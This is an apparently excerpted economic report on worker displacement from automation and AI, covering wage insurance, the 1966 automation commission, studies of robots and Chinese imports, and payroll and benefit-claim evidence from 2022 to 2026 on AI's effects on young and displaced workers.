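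*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers on either side of the age limit in the later, permanent version of the scheme. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the insurance. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years, and their total earnings were higher in the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work.

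Wage insurance could have done harm by tempting people into unsuitable jobs that left them on low pay when the payments ended. The higher long-run earnings suggest that it generally didn't. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also calculates that the scheme saved the government money, because workers claimed fewer benefits and paid more tax. The evidence covers only older workers displaced by trade. Younger people have more to gain from looking longer or retraining, so they might respond differently.

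### The cost of help and the size of the loss

Most American programmes have been far too small to make up for what displaced workers lose. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a worker whose pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000. If training earns the same 7 percent return as ordinary schooling, restoring the lost $5,000 a year would take an investment of

$5,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ $71,000.

About 20 months of training would cost $30,000 directly and $40,000 in lost earnings. The typical programme spent about a tenth as much, and the researchers thought a $3,000 course could be expected to raise earnings by only 2 or 3 percent.

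TAA was much more generous. Median support between 2001 and 2016 was $7,500 a year for training and about $15,000 a year in extended benefits, or $45,000 for someone who received both for two years. That was about 1.7 times the previous annual pay of the workers in Hyman's study, the same multiple as the average loss that Davis and von Wachter estimated for American men in mass layoffs. But two-thirds of the money replaced wages during training, and only about half of participants received training that TAA paid for.

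Sweden spends more on such help, and its employers also fund job-security councils, under agreements with unions, to advise workers given notice. The lowest-paid workers in shrinking occupations still had sizeable losses, though the study that measured them did not test any particular programme.

### Help for workers displaced by AI

TAA no longer accepts new workers. The Labor Department had to stop deciding petitions when the programme expired on June 30, 2022, although people already in it could keep their benefits (Department of Labor, 2022). By December 9, 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were undecided, according to USW's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024), a fact sheet on the steelworkers' union's website. In June 2026 the government was still telling states how to request money for the phase-out.

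A bill in the 2025–26 House would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance and extend it to agency staff and teleworkers, according to congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*. Under the old rules, workers replaced by AI would have qualified only if imports or their employer's moving work abroad had also contributed to their job loss.

Proposals that mention AI directly have been modest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to use discretionary money, where appropriate, for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI. The plan was a policy statement and created no entitlement. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI, which would help count displaced workers but would not pay them anything.

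People who lose jobs to AI can apply to the general programme for displaced workers, which Congress reorganised in 2014, because eligibility does not depend on the cause of the layoff. In 2016–17, only a minority of people in that programme and the related one for other adults received any training.

A special programme for AI would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. TAA's investigators could demand confidential data from companies, yet they disagreed about the role of imports often enough for Hyman to base a study on their disagreements. The cause might be even harder to establish when a company adopts AI, reorganises and loses customers in the same year. Jacobson and colleagues argued against tying help to the cause of a layoff, because long-serving workers outside manufacturing also lost about 20 percent of their earnings. They proposed that workers and firms pay small regular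 contributions into a wage insurance fund for all experienced workers. President Obama later proposed a national wage insurance programme, but the American scheme only ever covered workers displaced by trade.

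## Why total employment recovered when many displaced workers did not

Two years after passing its first laws to help displaced workers, Congress set up a commission to find out whether automation was causing mass unemployment. The unemployment rate had risen slowly from about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It was still about 5 percent in August 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson signed the law creating the commission, according to Conversable Economist (2014).

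### The 1966 commission

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress had 14 members, including Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. In their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they blamed the high unemployment on weak demand. If each worker produces more every year and more people want jobs, the country has to buy more every year to keep them all busy:

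output growth needed to hold unemployment steady = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours per worker

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew 2.4 percent a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year. Unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, even though output per hour kept rising.

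The commission's summary was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It thought demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long, while technology helped determine which people they were. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out that coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, and called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope. For people who lost their jobs or could not find one, the commission recommended:

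- public service jobs, with the government as employer of last resort
- a minimum income for families
- 14 years of free public education, and retraining throughout life
- a national computer system to match people with vacancies
- permanent help for families who wanted to leave declining areas

Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency. *Automation and the State*, an essay in *Commentary*, was more pessimistic. It argued that output had grown by as much as 6 percent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The industries shedding workers, such as cars and steel, were mature and unlikely to sell much more.

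By February 1966 unemployment was down to 3.8 percent, so the commission was right that growth could create enough jobs overall.

### How an economy replaces lost jobs

A machine can save jobs in its own industry by making the product cheaper. If the machine halves the labour needed per unit, sales have to double to keep everyone employed. The Linotype made typesetting cheap and newspapers bought much more of it, but builders did not buy more stone when planers lowered its price.

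Jobs can also grow in other industries, because people who pay less for shoes can spend more on other things, and so can factory owners whose profits have risen. Total employment can recover this way even if the automated industry shrinks, but the new jobs are then in other trades and often in other towns.

New tasks are another source of work. Computers replaced some clerks, and companies then needed programmers and database analysts.

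Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show why these forces may not be enough. They start from

total pay = value of output × labour's share of that value

Automation raises the value of an industry's output but lowers the share paid to workers. Suppose an industry produces $100 million worth of goods and pays its workers 60 percent of that, or $60 million. After it automates, the workers' share falls to 50 percent. Total pay rises to $65 million if output grows to $130 million, but falls to $55 million if output grows only to $110 million. The machines that harm workers most are therefore those that replace people without saving much money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example.

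As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, labour's share of the value of farm output fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. But total demand for labour rose because the economy was shifting towards industry, where labour's share was much higher and grew from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

### New work since 1940

The best evidence on new tasks comes from the list of job titles that Census Bureau clerks use to classify what people write on their forms. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the list and picks out titles that seemed to describe new kinds of work, such as fingernail technician in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010. It estimates that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and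 46 percent in factory production.

The 60 percent figure is approximate because the bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if a quarter of an occupation's titles were new, a quarter of its workers held them. When they tested this method on the full 1940 census, the number of workers in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of titles that were new, so 60 percent may be too high. New titles also don't always mean new jobs. The list gained "sommelier" in 2010, but restaurants had employed sommeliers long before.

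New work has also shifted from the middle of the pay scale toward the top and bottom. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, most of it has been in well-paid professions, and much of the rest in low-paid services. For people without a college education, new work in low-paid personal and health services has replaced most of the middle-paid new work that disappeared. A machinist displaced in 1995 could therefore find that much of the new work required a degree or paid less than his old job.

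Autor and colleagues also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. Inventions that improved what an occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails, led to new job titles and more employment. Inventions that took over an occupation's tasks, such as automatic mail-processing equipment, reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. So a machine that takes over some of an occupation's tasks probably won't create new ones for that occupation.

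New jobs also tend to come from different employers than the ones that cut jobs. Esposito and Zhang (2026) calculate in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that between 1982 and 1998, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million a year. This comparison favors new firms because a firm in its first year can only add jobs. But the new firms kept about 80 percent of their initial payroll after five years, and by 1998 firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers.

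Esposito and Zhang, who both work with the AI company micro1, also found that job losses came first. In industries more exposed to automation patents, older firms had already fallen behind in employment by 1982, and new firms had made up little of the gap. New firms seem to have made up more of it by 1998, but by then the margins of error are larger than the estimates.

### The balance since the 1980s

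Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry accounts to estimate how automation and new tasks affected total American pay per head of population.

| Percent per year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in output per person | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Effect of automation | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Effect of new tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in total pay per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because the table leaves out some small effects, such as shifts between industries.)

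In the first period, new tasks almost exactly offset automation. In the second, they offset only half of it, and the shortfall of 0.35 percent a year reduced demand for labour by about 10 percent over the thirty years. Slower output growth held down pay even more.

These are indirect estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed falls in labour's share of an industry's output to automation when wages and the cost of capital could not fully explain them, and attributed unexplained rises to new tasks. This method assumes competitive markets, so it would also count a fall caused by weaker unions or more powerful employers as automation.

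The patent study also found that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 and that the boost from other inventions has not grown to match. The study describes its measures as too rough to be conclusive. Counts of new job titles don't show a clear slowdown in new work. Esposito and Zhang report that, by one count, titles added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent of work in 2000, but an earlier count by Lin put the share at 4.4 percent.

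### A town with more jobs

Even if new tasks fully replace the lost ones, the displaced workers may not get the new work. Suppose a factory closes in a town where 1,000 people have jobs, and 300 of them lose theirs. Over the next ten years, new employers create 320 jobs. Young people starting work and people moving in take 200 of these, and displaced workers take the other 120.

| | Before | After |
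| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Adults of working age | 1,250 | 1,450 |
| Share of adults with a job | 80% | 70% |
| Displaced workers without a job | 0 | 180 |

The town has 20 more jobs than before, but 180 of the displaced workers are still without one. The share of adults with a job has fallen as a result, but this measure can miss such losses. If those 180 people had moved away, the town would have 1,270 adults, and the share would be back at 80 percent even though none of them had found work there.

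### Robots in American regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, looked for places where new jobs had not made up for the lost ones. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and estimated each one's exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

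An area where a fifth of workers built cars would have an exposure of 4 if carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other local industry added any. As in the study of career values, the researchers used the spread of robots in Europe to predict their spread in America.

One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas that had no exposure. That is about six jobs per robot. Some of these were in shops and building firms, which lost business when factory workers had less to spend. The most exposed areas had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were simply in decline already. Michigan was the worst affected state, particularly Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?*

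The estimated national loss is smaller because people everywhere gain from cheaper cars and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. In a country with about 200 million people of working age, 0.2 points is about 400,000 jobs.

Critics mostly dispute the national figure. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions, praised the local estimates in an early draft but called the assumptions behind the national ones largely unrealistic. Econlib (2017) argued that a local loss shows almost nothing about total employment, since workers who lose jobs in Detroit might move to Texas.

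The International Federation of Robotics went further and called the findings "wrong", according to The Robot Report, because American car industry jobs rose 22 percent between 2013 and 2018 while the number of robots worldwide grew quickly. This objection is weak because it covers a different period, and car jobs might have grown even more without the robots.

Local job losses from robots in the United States are fairly well established, but the national total is much less certain, especially given evidence from other countries. According to *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022), Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised wages and had no clear effect on employment in a range of developed countries. German factories also kept most of their existing workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that robots do less harm in countries like Germany, where the workforce is ageing and robots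 replace scarce workers.

### Places hit by Chinese imports

The best evidence of who takes the new jobs when a region loses its old ones comes from import competition rather than automation. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses linked American payroll and census records from 2000 to 2019 to follow both the regions and the people who had been working in them. The table compares regions one standard deviation apart in exposure to Chinese imports. The first three rows are percentages of the region's working-age population in 2000, and the last is the change in percentage points.

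| Effect of higher exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of adults with a job | −1.4 | −1.0 |

As in the invented town, the more exposed regions had gained jobs relative to the others by 2019, but a smaller share of their adults were working. The margin of error for that decline just includes zero. All of the gain in total jobs came after 2010. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, hotels and restaurants. Most of the new jobs were in industries that pay less than manufacturing.

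Former factory workers filled few of these jobs. Employment outside manufacturing grew by roughly ten times the number of additional factory workers who moved into it. Most of the new workers had been under 18 in 2000 or were immigrants in their first American job. Factory workforces, like those of the telephone exchanges, shrank mainly because fewer young people joined them.

People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job in 2010 if they lived in a region more exposed to import competition. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but the earnings of workers in those regions had not fully recovered, and those who started on low or middling pay were less likely to have moved up to well-paid work. Workers from more exposed regions were also less likely to have taken a job in another region. This is evidence against the idea that displaced workers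 simply move to where the jobs are, at least for import competition.

All these figures compare more exposed regions with less exposed ones, so they don't measure how Chinese imports affected national employment.

### Is the record reassuring?

In 1929 John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment", and decades later Wassily Leontief doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Neither prediction has come true. In 1966 a US commission on automation correctly argued that faster growth would bring unemployment down. Even the regions hit hardest by Chinese imports eventually gained jobs, many of which went to women, Hispanic Americans and immigrants. When dial telephones reduced the need for operators, young women found other work.

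People who are not reassured can accept all of this and still argue that the economy adjusted largely by hiring other people, so the recovery in total employment is no evidence that displaced workers recovered. Workers can also do better than the places where they worked. Men who had worked in British port districts before containers did about as well as similar men elsewhere, while the districts themselves fell behind.

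Both sides are right about the facts. They disagree mainly about whether newcomers' gains make up for displaced workers' losses. Displaced workers themselves are compensated only if some of those gains reach them, which was the purpose of the commission's income floor and public jobs.

The reassuring view that total employment recovers after automation describes the past better than it predicts the future, because it depends on demand growing fast enough and new tasks continuing to appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest that new tasks have not kept pace with automation since the 1980s. Recovery can also come too late to help displaced workers. The regions most exposed to Chinese imports did not begin to gain jobs relative to other regions until 2011, when a factory worker who was 50 in 2000 was 61.

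## Which workers AI has affected so far, 2022–2026

Most employment data show no widespread job loss in the nearly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work that AI does well, and economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

### How economists measure exposure

Employers rarely report which work they have handed to AI, so most studies compare occupations by their AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. For the best-known measure, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) took a standard list of the tasks in each occupation and rated whether a language model such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that meet this threshold, so a job with ten tasks scores about 0.5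 if five of them do.

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, used these scores to sort people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Occupations that scored 0.49 or more, such as customer service representatives and software developers, were in the most exposed quarter. Truck drivers and nursing assistants were in the least exposed quarter.

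These scores describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The AI company Anthropic measures actual use by counting how often people use its model Claude for each occupation's tasks. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which Claude helps the user do it. However, Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs. Other researchers have used conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, or matched what AI can do to the human abilities each job needs.

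The measures of AI exposure agree fairly well. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reports an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between potential exposure and workers' own reports of using AI. But several clerical and office occupations rank high on potential exposure and low on current use, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Clerical workers can therefore look like one of the most threatened groups or a fairly safe one, depending on the measure.

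Exposure scores alone do not predict job loss. If AI makes a firm's accountants faster, the firm may dismiss some of them, or it may cut its prices and win enough new clients to keep them all.

Workers exposed to AI are quite different from those displaced by earlier automation, such as the dockers, most of whom the British census classed as unskilled. In California, 46 percent of benefit claimants from the most exposed occupations had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 6 percent from the least exposed. Exposed workers also tend to earn more and are more likely to be women. The closest historical parallels are probably the telephone operators and typists, who also did office work, although few of them had degrees.

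### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study first came out in August 2025 and has been updated several times. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure score.

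Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. So there was no general collapse in exposed work. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022 there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the others. The shortfall is

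1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19 percent.

The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap has widened. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no such gap, and their numbers in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

About 57 percent of the young workers were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022, so growth elsewhere made up for most of the decline. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds at these firms fell by 1.9 percent.

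Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data to test whether the effect on employment depends on how people use AI. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people more often had Claude do the work for them. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure lost about 10 percent of its workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 percent of those aged 26 to 30, relative to other occupations, with no detectable loss among those over 50. Young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work. Exposed young workers' employment also fell furthest behind in the states where people use Claude most.

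One possible reason AI affects young workers first is that it is good at what textbooks teach. New graduates have plenty of that knowledge but little that comes from experience. Payroll records support this explanation only weakly, because the link between textbook knowledge and slow job growth is no longer statistically significant once researchers adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

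Pay has hardly changed. Starting salaries for young workers showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI, and people of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises than others. But the records cover only base salary, and many exposed jobs pay large bonuses or shares.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Critics accept that young people in exposed occupations have done badly but blame other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. According to the Brookings review, economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it easier to send junior jobs abroad or less attractive to train beginners.

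Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and adjusting for other differences between them. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points. "ns" again means not distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Adjusting for | Gap |
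| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (ns) |
| All three | −8.0 (ns) |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. Brynjolfsson says in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘It’s not going away’*, that this is because the industries most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, use little AI. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on pre-2020 data and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

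Over-hiring by technology companies isn't a good explanation either, since leaving out those companies, or all computer occupations, barely changes the result. Exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the boom. The remaining 17 are harder to attribute to the pandemic.

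The evidence on remote work and outsourcing is mixed. The pattern also appears among young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. But Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could and still found an effect of exposure to AI, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

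Education is the most serious challenge to attributing the gap to AI. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. They also found a gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to age 30. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

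The 19 percent shortfall also can't be assumed to hold for the whole country. The study covers only a sample of ADP's clients, which include few very small firms. In the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll records. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the bureau weighted its 2024 survey.

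### Studies that find little effect

Researchers using national surveys have mostly found no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked how fast the mix of occupations is changing. After 33 months, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* described the labour market as broadly stable. In June 2026, the lab's researchers still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. They also found that occupations were growing and shrinking about as fast as when computers and the internet arrived.

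*AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, used five measures of exposure to AI and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used administrative records and found that firms adopting AI did not significantly change their employment. The Danish study is useful because it looks at actual adoption, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

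Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no general job loss. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so even a large drop among them would barely change a national average. And a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines the young people who should be most affected by AI. It finds that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but does not change the conclusion. EPI's *Class of 2026* similarly concludes that exposure to AI does not seem to be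 behind the weak job market for young graduates.

Surveys like the one Fairlie and Wu used include few recent graduates in any one occupation. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoided that problem by using administrative records of graduates' jobs and earnings. They gave each college major an exposure score:

exposure of a major = sum over occupations of (share of its graduates who used to enter the occupation × the occupation's exposure score)

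If 60 percent of a major's graduates entered an occupation scoring 0.7 and the rest entered one scoring 0.2, the major would score 0.5. The shares come from the period before ChatGPT, so they can't reflect graduates who changed their plans because of AI.

Graduates of the most exposed majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, much as some would-be telephone operators ended up waiting tables. The study doesn't establish whether AI caused these declines, because the same majors also lead to jobs at technology companies that were cutting back. But it suggests that unemployment rates miss much of what has happened to recent graduates.

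### Missing hires and dismissals

In the payroll records, the gap for young workers comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Hiring rates also fell, and a gap opened in young workers' hiring rates between more and less exposed occupations.

The investment economist Torsten Slok disputes the idea of an AI jobs crisis, arguing that hiring has been slow across the American economy and that this alone hurts people looking for a first job. Slow hiring could also produce a gap between more and less exposed occupations, because exposed jobs are more likely to need a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

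So far, AI has mostly hurt people starting out in an occupation, as mechanization did in English bootmaking. At the telephone exchanges, though, established operators over 25 lost the most work. The difference may be that a dial exchange removed most of the operators' work in a city in one night, whereas a firm adopting AI can keep its experienced accountants and not replace the juniors who leave.

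People who were 23 when ChatGPT came out were 26 or 27 by mid-2026. Employment growth for workers aged 26 to 30 was 5 to 7 points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, depending on which firms the researchers included, and only the 7-point gap is statistically significant. If the gap is moving up the age range, people who missed a first job in an exposed occupation may not be getting in later, but it is too early to tell.

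The California benefit claims are the best source on dismissals. Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI made 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the increase is not statistically significant. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues' *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports that the latest figures, for September, were within the normal range.

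Claims did rise in some groups. Exposed workers with bachelor's degrees filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022, more than 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. The 2023 peak probably had more to do with technology companies reversing their pandemic hiring than with AI, which few firms had yet adopted widely. That reversal is a weaker explanation for claims still being high three years later.

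This needn't contradict the payroll study. Total departures include people who quit, so layoffs can rise while departures fall if fewer people quit. Young people often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, so the claims can't show how many of them lost jobs.

To check that benefit claims would reflect AI layoffs, the researchers found six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs in 2024 and 2025 to AI. Weekly claims from their workers had been steady at around 100. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, and a disproportionate number came from workers in high-exposure occupations. About 58 percent of the people laid off claimed benefits within ten weeks. The rest may have found work quickly, not known about the benefits or not qualified for them.

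No study appears to have followed people dismissed because of AI into their next jobs and compared their earnings with those of similar workers. For now, the best guide to what they may lose is research, such as the Goldman Sachs estimates, on people displaced by older technologies.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, the most for any November since 2022, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of these cuts, or 28 percent, to AI. In the first 11 months of 2026, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025 and 21 percent of all announced cuts. Both AI counts come from a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

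Between 2023 and 2025, about 1.1 million Americans a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the government's displacement survey. The announced AI cuts equal about an eighth of that number, but they include newer employees, whom the survey figure leaves out, so AI's share of all job losses must be less than an eighth.

The counts may also be too high or too low. Chief executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, because blaming it for layoffs sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people, as the Brookings review notes. Announced cuts are plans, and some take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, which leaves time for retirements to account for some of the reduction. But a company that just stops hiring junior workers announces nothing, so the counts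 miss the main effect in the payroll data.

The number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. November's count was more than 16 times October's, which implies only about 1,300 in October, so a few large announcements can make a trend appear or disappear. The companies citing AI are also changing. Most of November's AI cuts came from outside the technology industry, including consumer goods makers and insurers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most they have announced in any month on record. Even so, employers overall had announced 41 percent fewer cuts by the end of November than a year earlier, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

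### Which exposed workers could adjust

If dismissals do become common, some workers will cope better than others. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, which employ about 96 percent of American workers, on how well the people in them could handle losing their jobs. Their index combines four things:

- **Savings** that people can spend quickly, which let them search longer instead of taking the first job they find
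- **Skills** that other occupations also use, with more weight on occupations that the government expects to grow
- **Local job density**, since displaced workers in crowded labour markets are more likely to find work in the same occupation
- **Age**, measured by the share of workers who are 55 or older

Exposed workers were better prepared than average. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median on the index. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the lowest quarter. They are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86 percent of them are women, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university research site. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals in the Mountain West and Midwest, though big cities have more of them in total. Measures of AI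 exposure differ for clerical jobs, so it's uncertain how soon AI will threaten them.

The index is better for comparing occupations than for predicting what will happen to a particular person, since losses varied widely even among similar West German workers whose firms had closed. Well-paid workers may also lose more. Manning and Aguirre cite an American estimate that displacement cut wages by 20 percent for people with bachelor's degrees and 3 percent for high school dropouts, although a Swedish study found that more educated workers lost less.

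Savings matter even for well-paid workers, because unemployment benefits replace so little of their income. California pays at most $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. A software developer who earned $130,000 a year, or $2,500 a week, would get 18 percent of her old pay.

Transferable skills help only if the other jobs are still available. A bookkeeper could probably become an insurance clerk, but AI may reduce hiring for both. The index accounts for this only as far as the government's employment projections do. It also describes people who already have an occupation, so it cannot show how well a graduate who hasn't found a first job would adjust.

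## How fast AI could displace workers compared with earlier machines

A bookkeeper who loses her job will find another more easily if few other bookkeepers are looking at the same time. How many are looking depends on how fast the jobs disappear, which can differ greatly from how fast the technology improves or employers adopt it. Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, and the number of American operators peaked only in the late 1940s.

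### How fast earlier trades shrank

The table compares earlier machines. The last column is an average calculated from the totals.

| Technology | Scale | Time to spread | Jobs lost | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial telephones in one small city | Local | Minutes, after two or three years of preparation | Half to two-thirds of operators' jobs | All at once |
| Linotypes at 15 New York offices | Local | Under ten years, to 1895 | 36% of printers' jobs | Not known |
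| Computers at the *New York Times* | Local | 4 years (1974–78) | At least 38% of printers' jobs, 1974–80 | At least 7.7% |
| Dial telephones in the United States | National | 59 years | Operators' numbers peaked about 30 years in | None at first |
| Boot machinery in England | National | About 60 years | About 70% of artisans' jobs | 2% |
| McKay stitcher in the United States | National | About 10 years | About 27% of shoemakers' jobs | 3% |
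| Stone planers in the United States | National | About 20 years | About half of stonecutters' jobs | 3.4% |
| Containers in British ports | National | About 10 years | 85% of registered dockers' jobs, 1965–88 | 7.9% |
| Power looms in Britain | National | 12 years to go from 10% to 55% of cotton cloth | 96% of hand weavers' jobs, 1832–60 | 10.6% |

Even the fastest national decline averaged only about 10 percent a year. American coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, an average decline of 8.4 percent a year. The sudden losses were local, and because automation spread slowly across the country, telephone companies could soften them by moving some operators to exchanges that were still manual.

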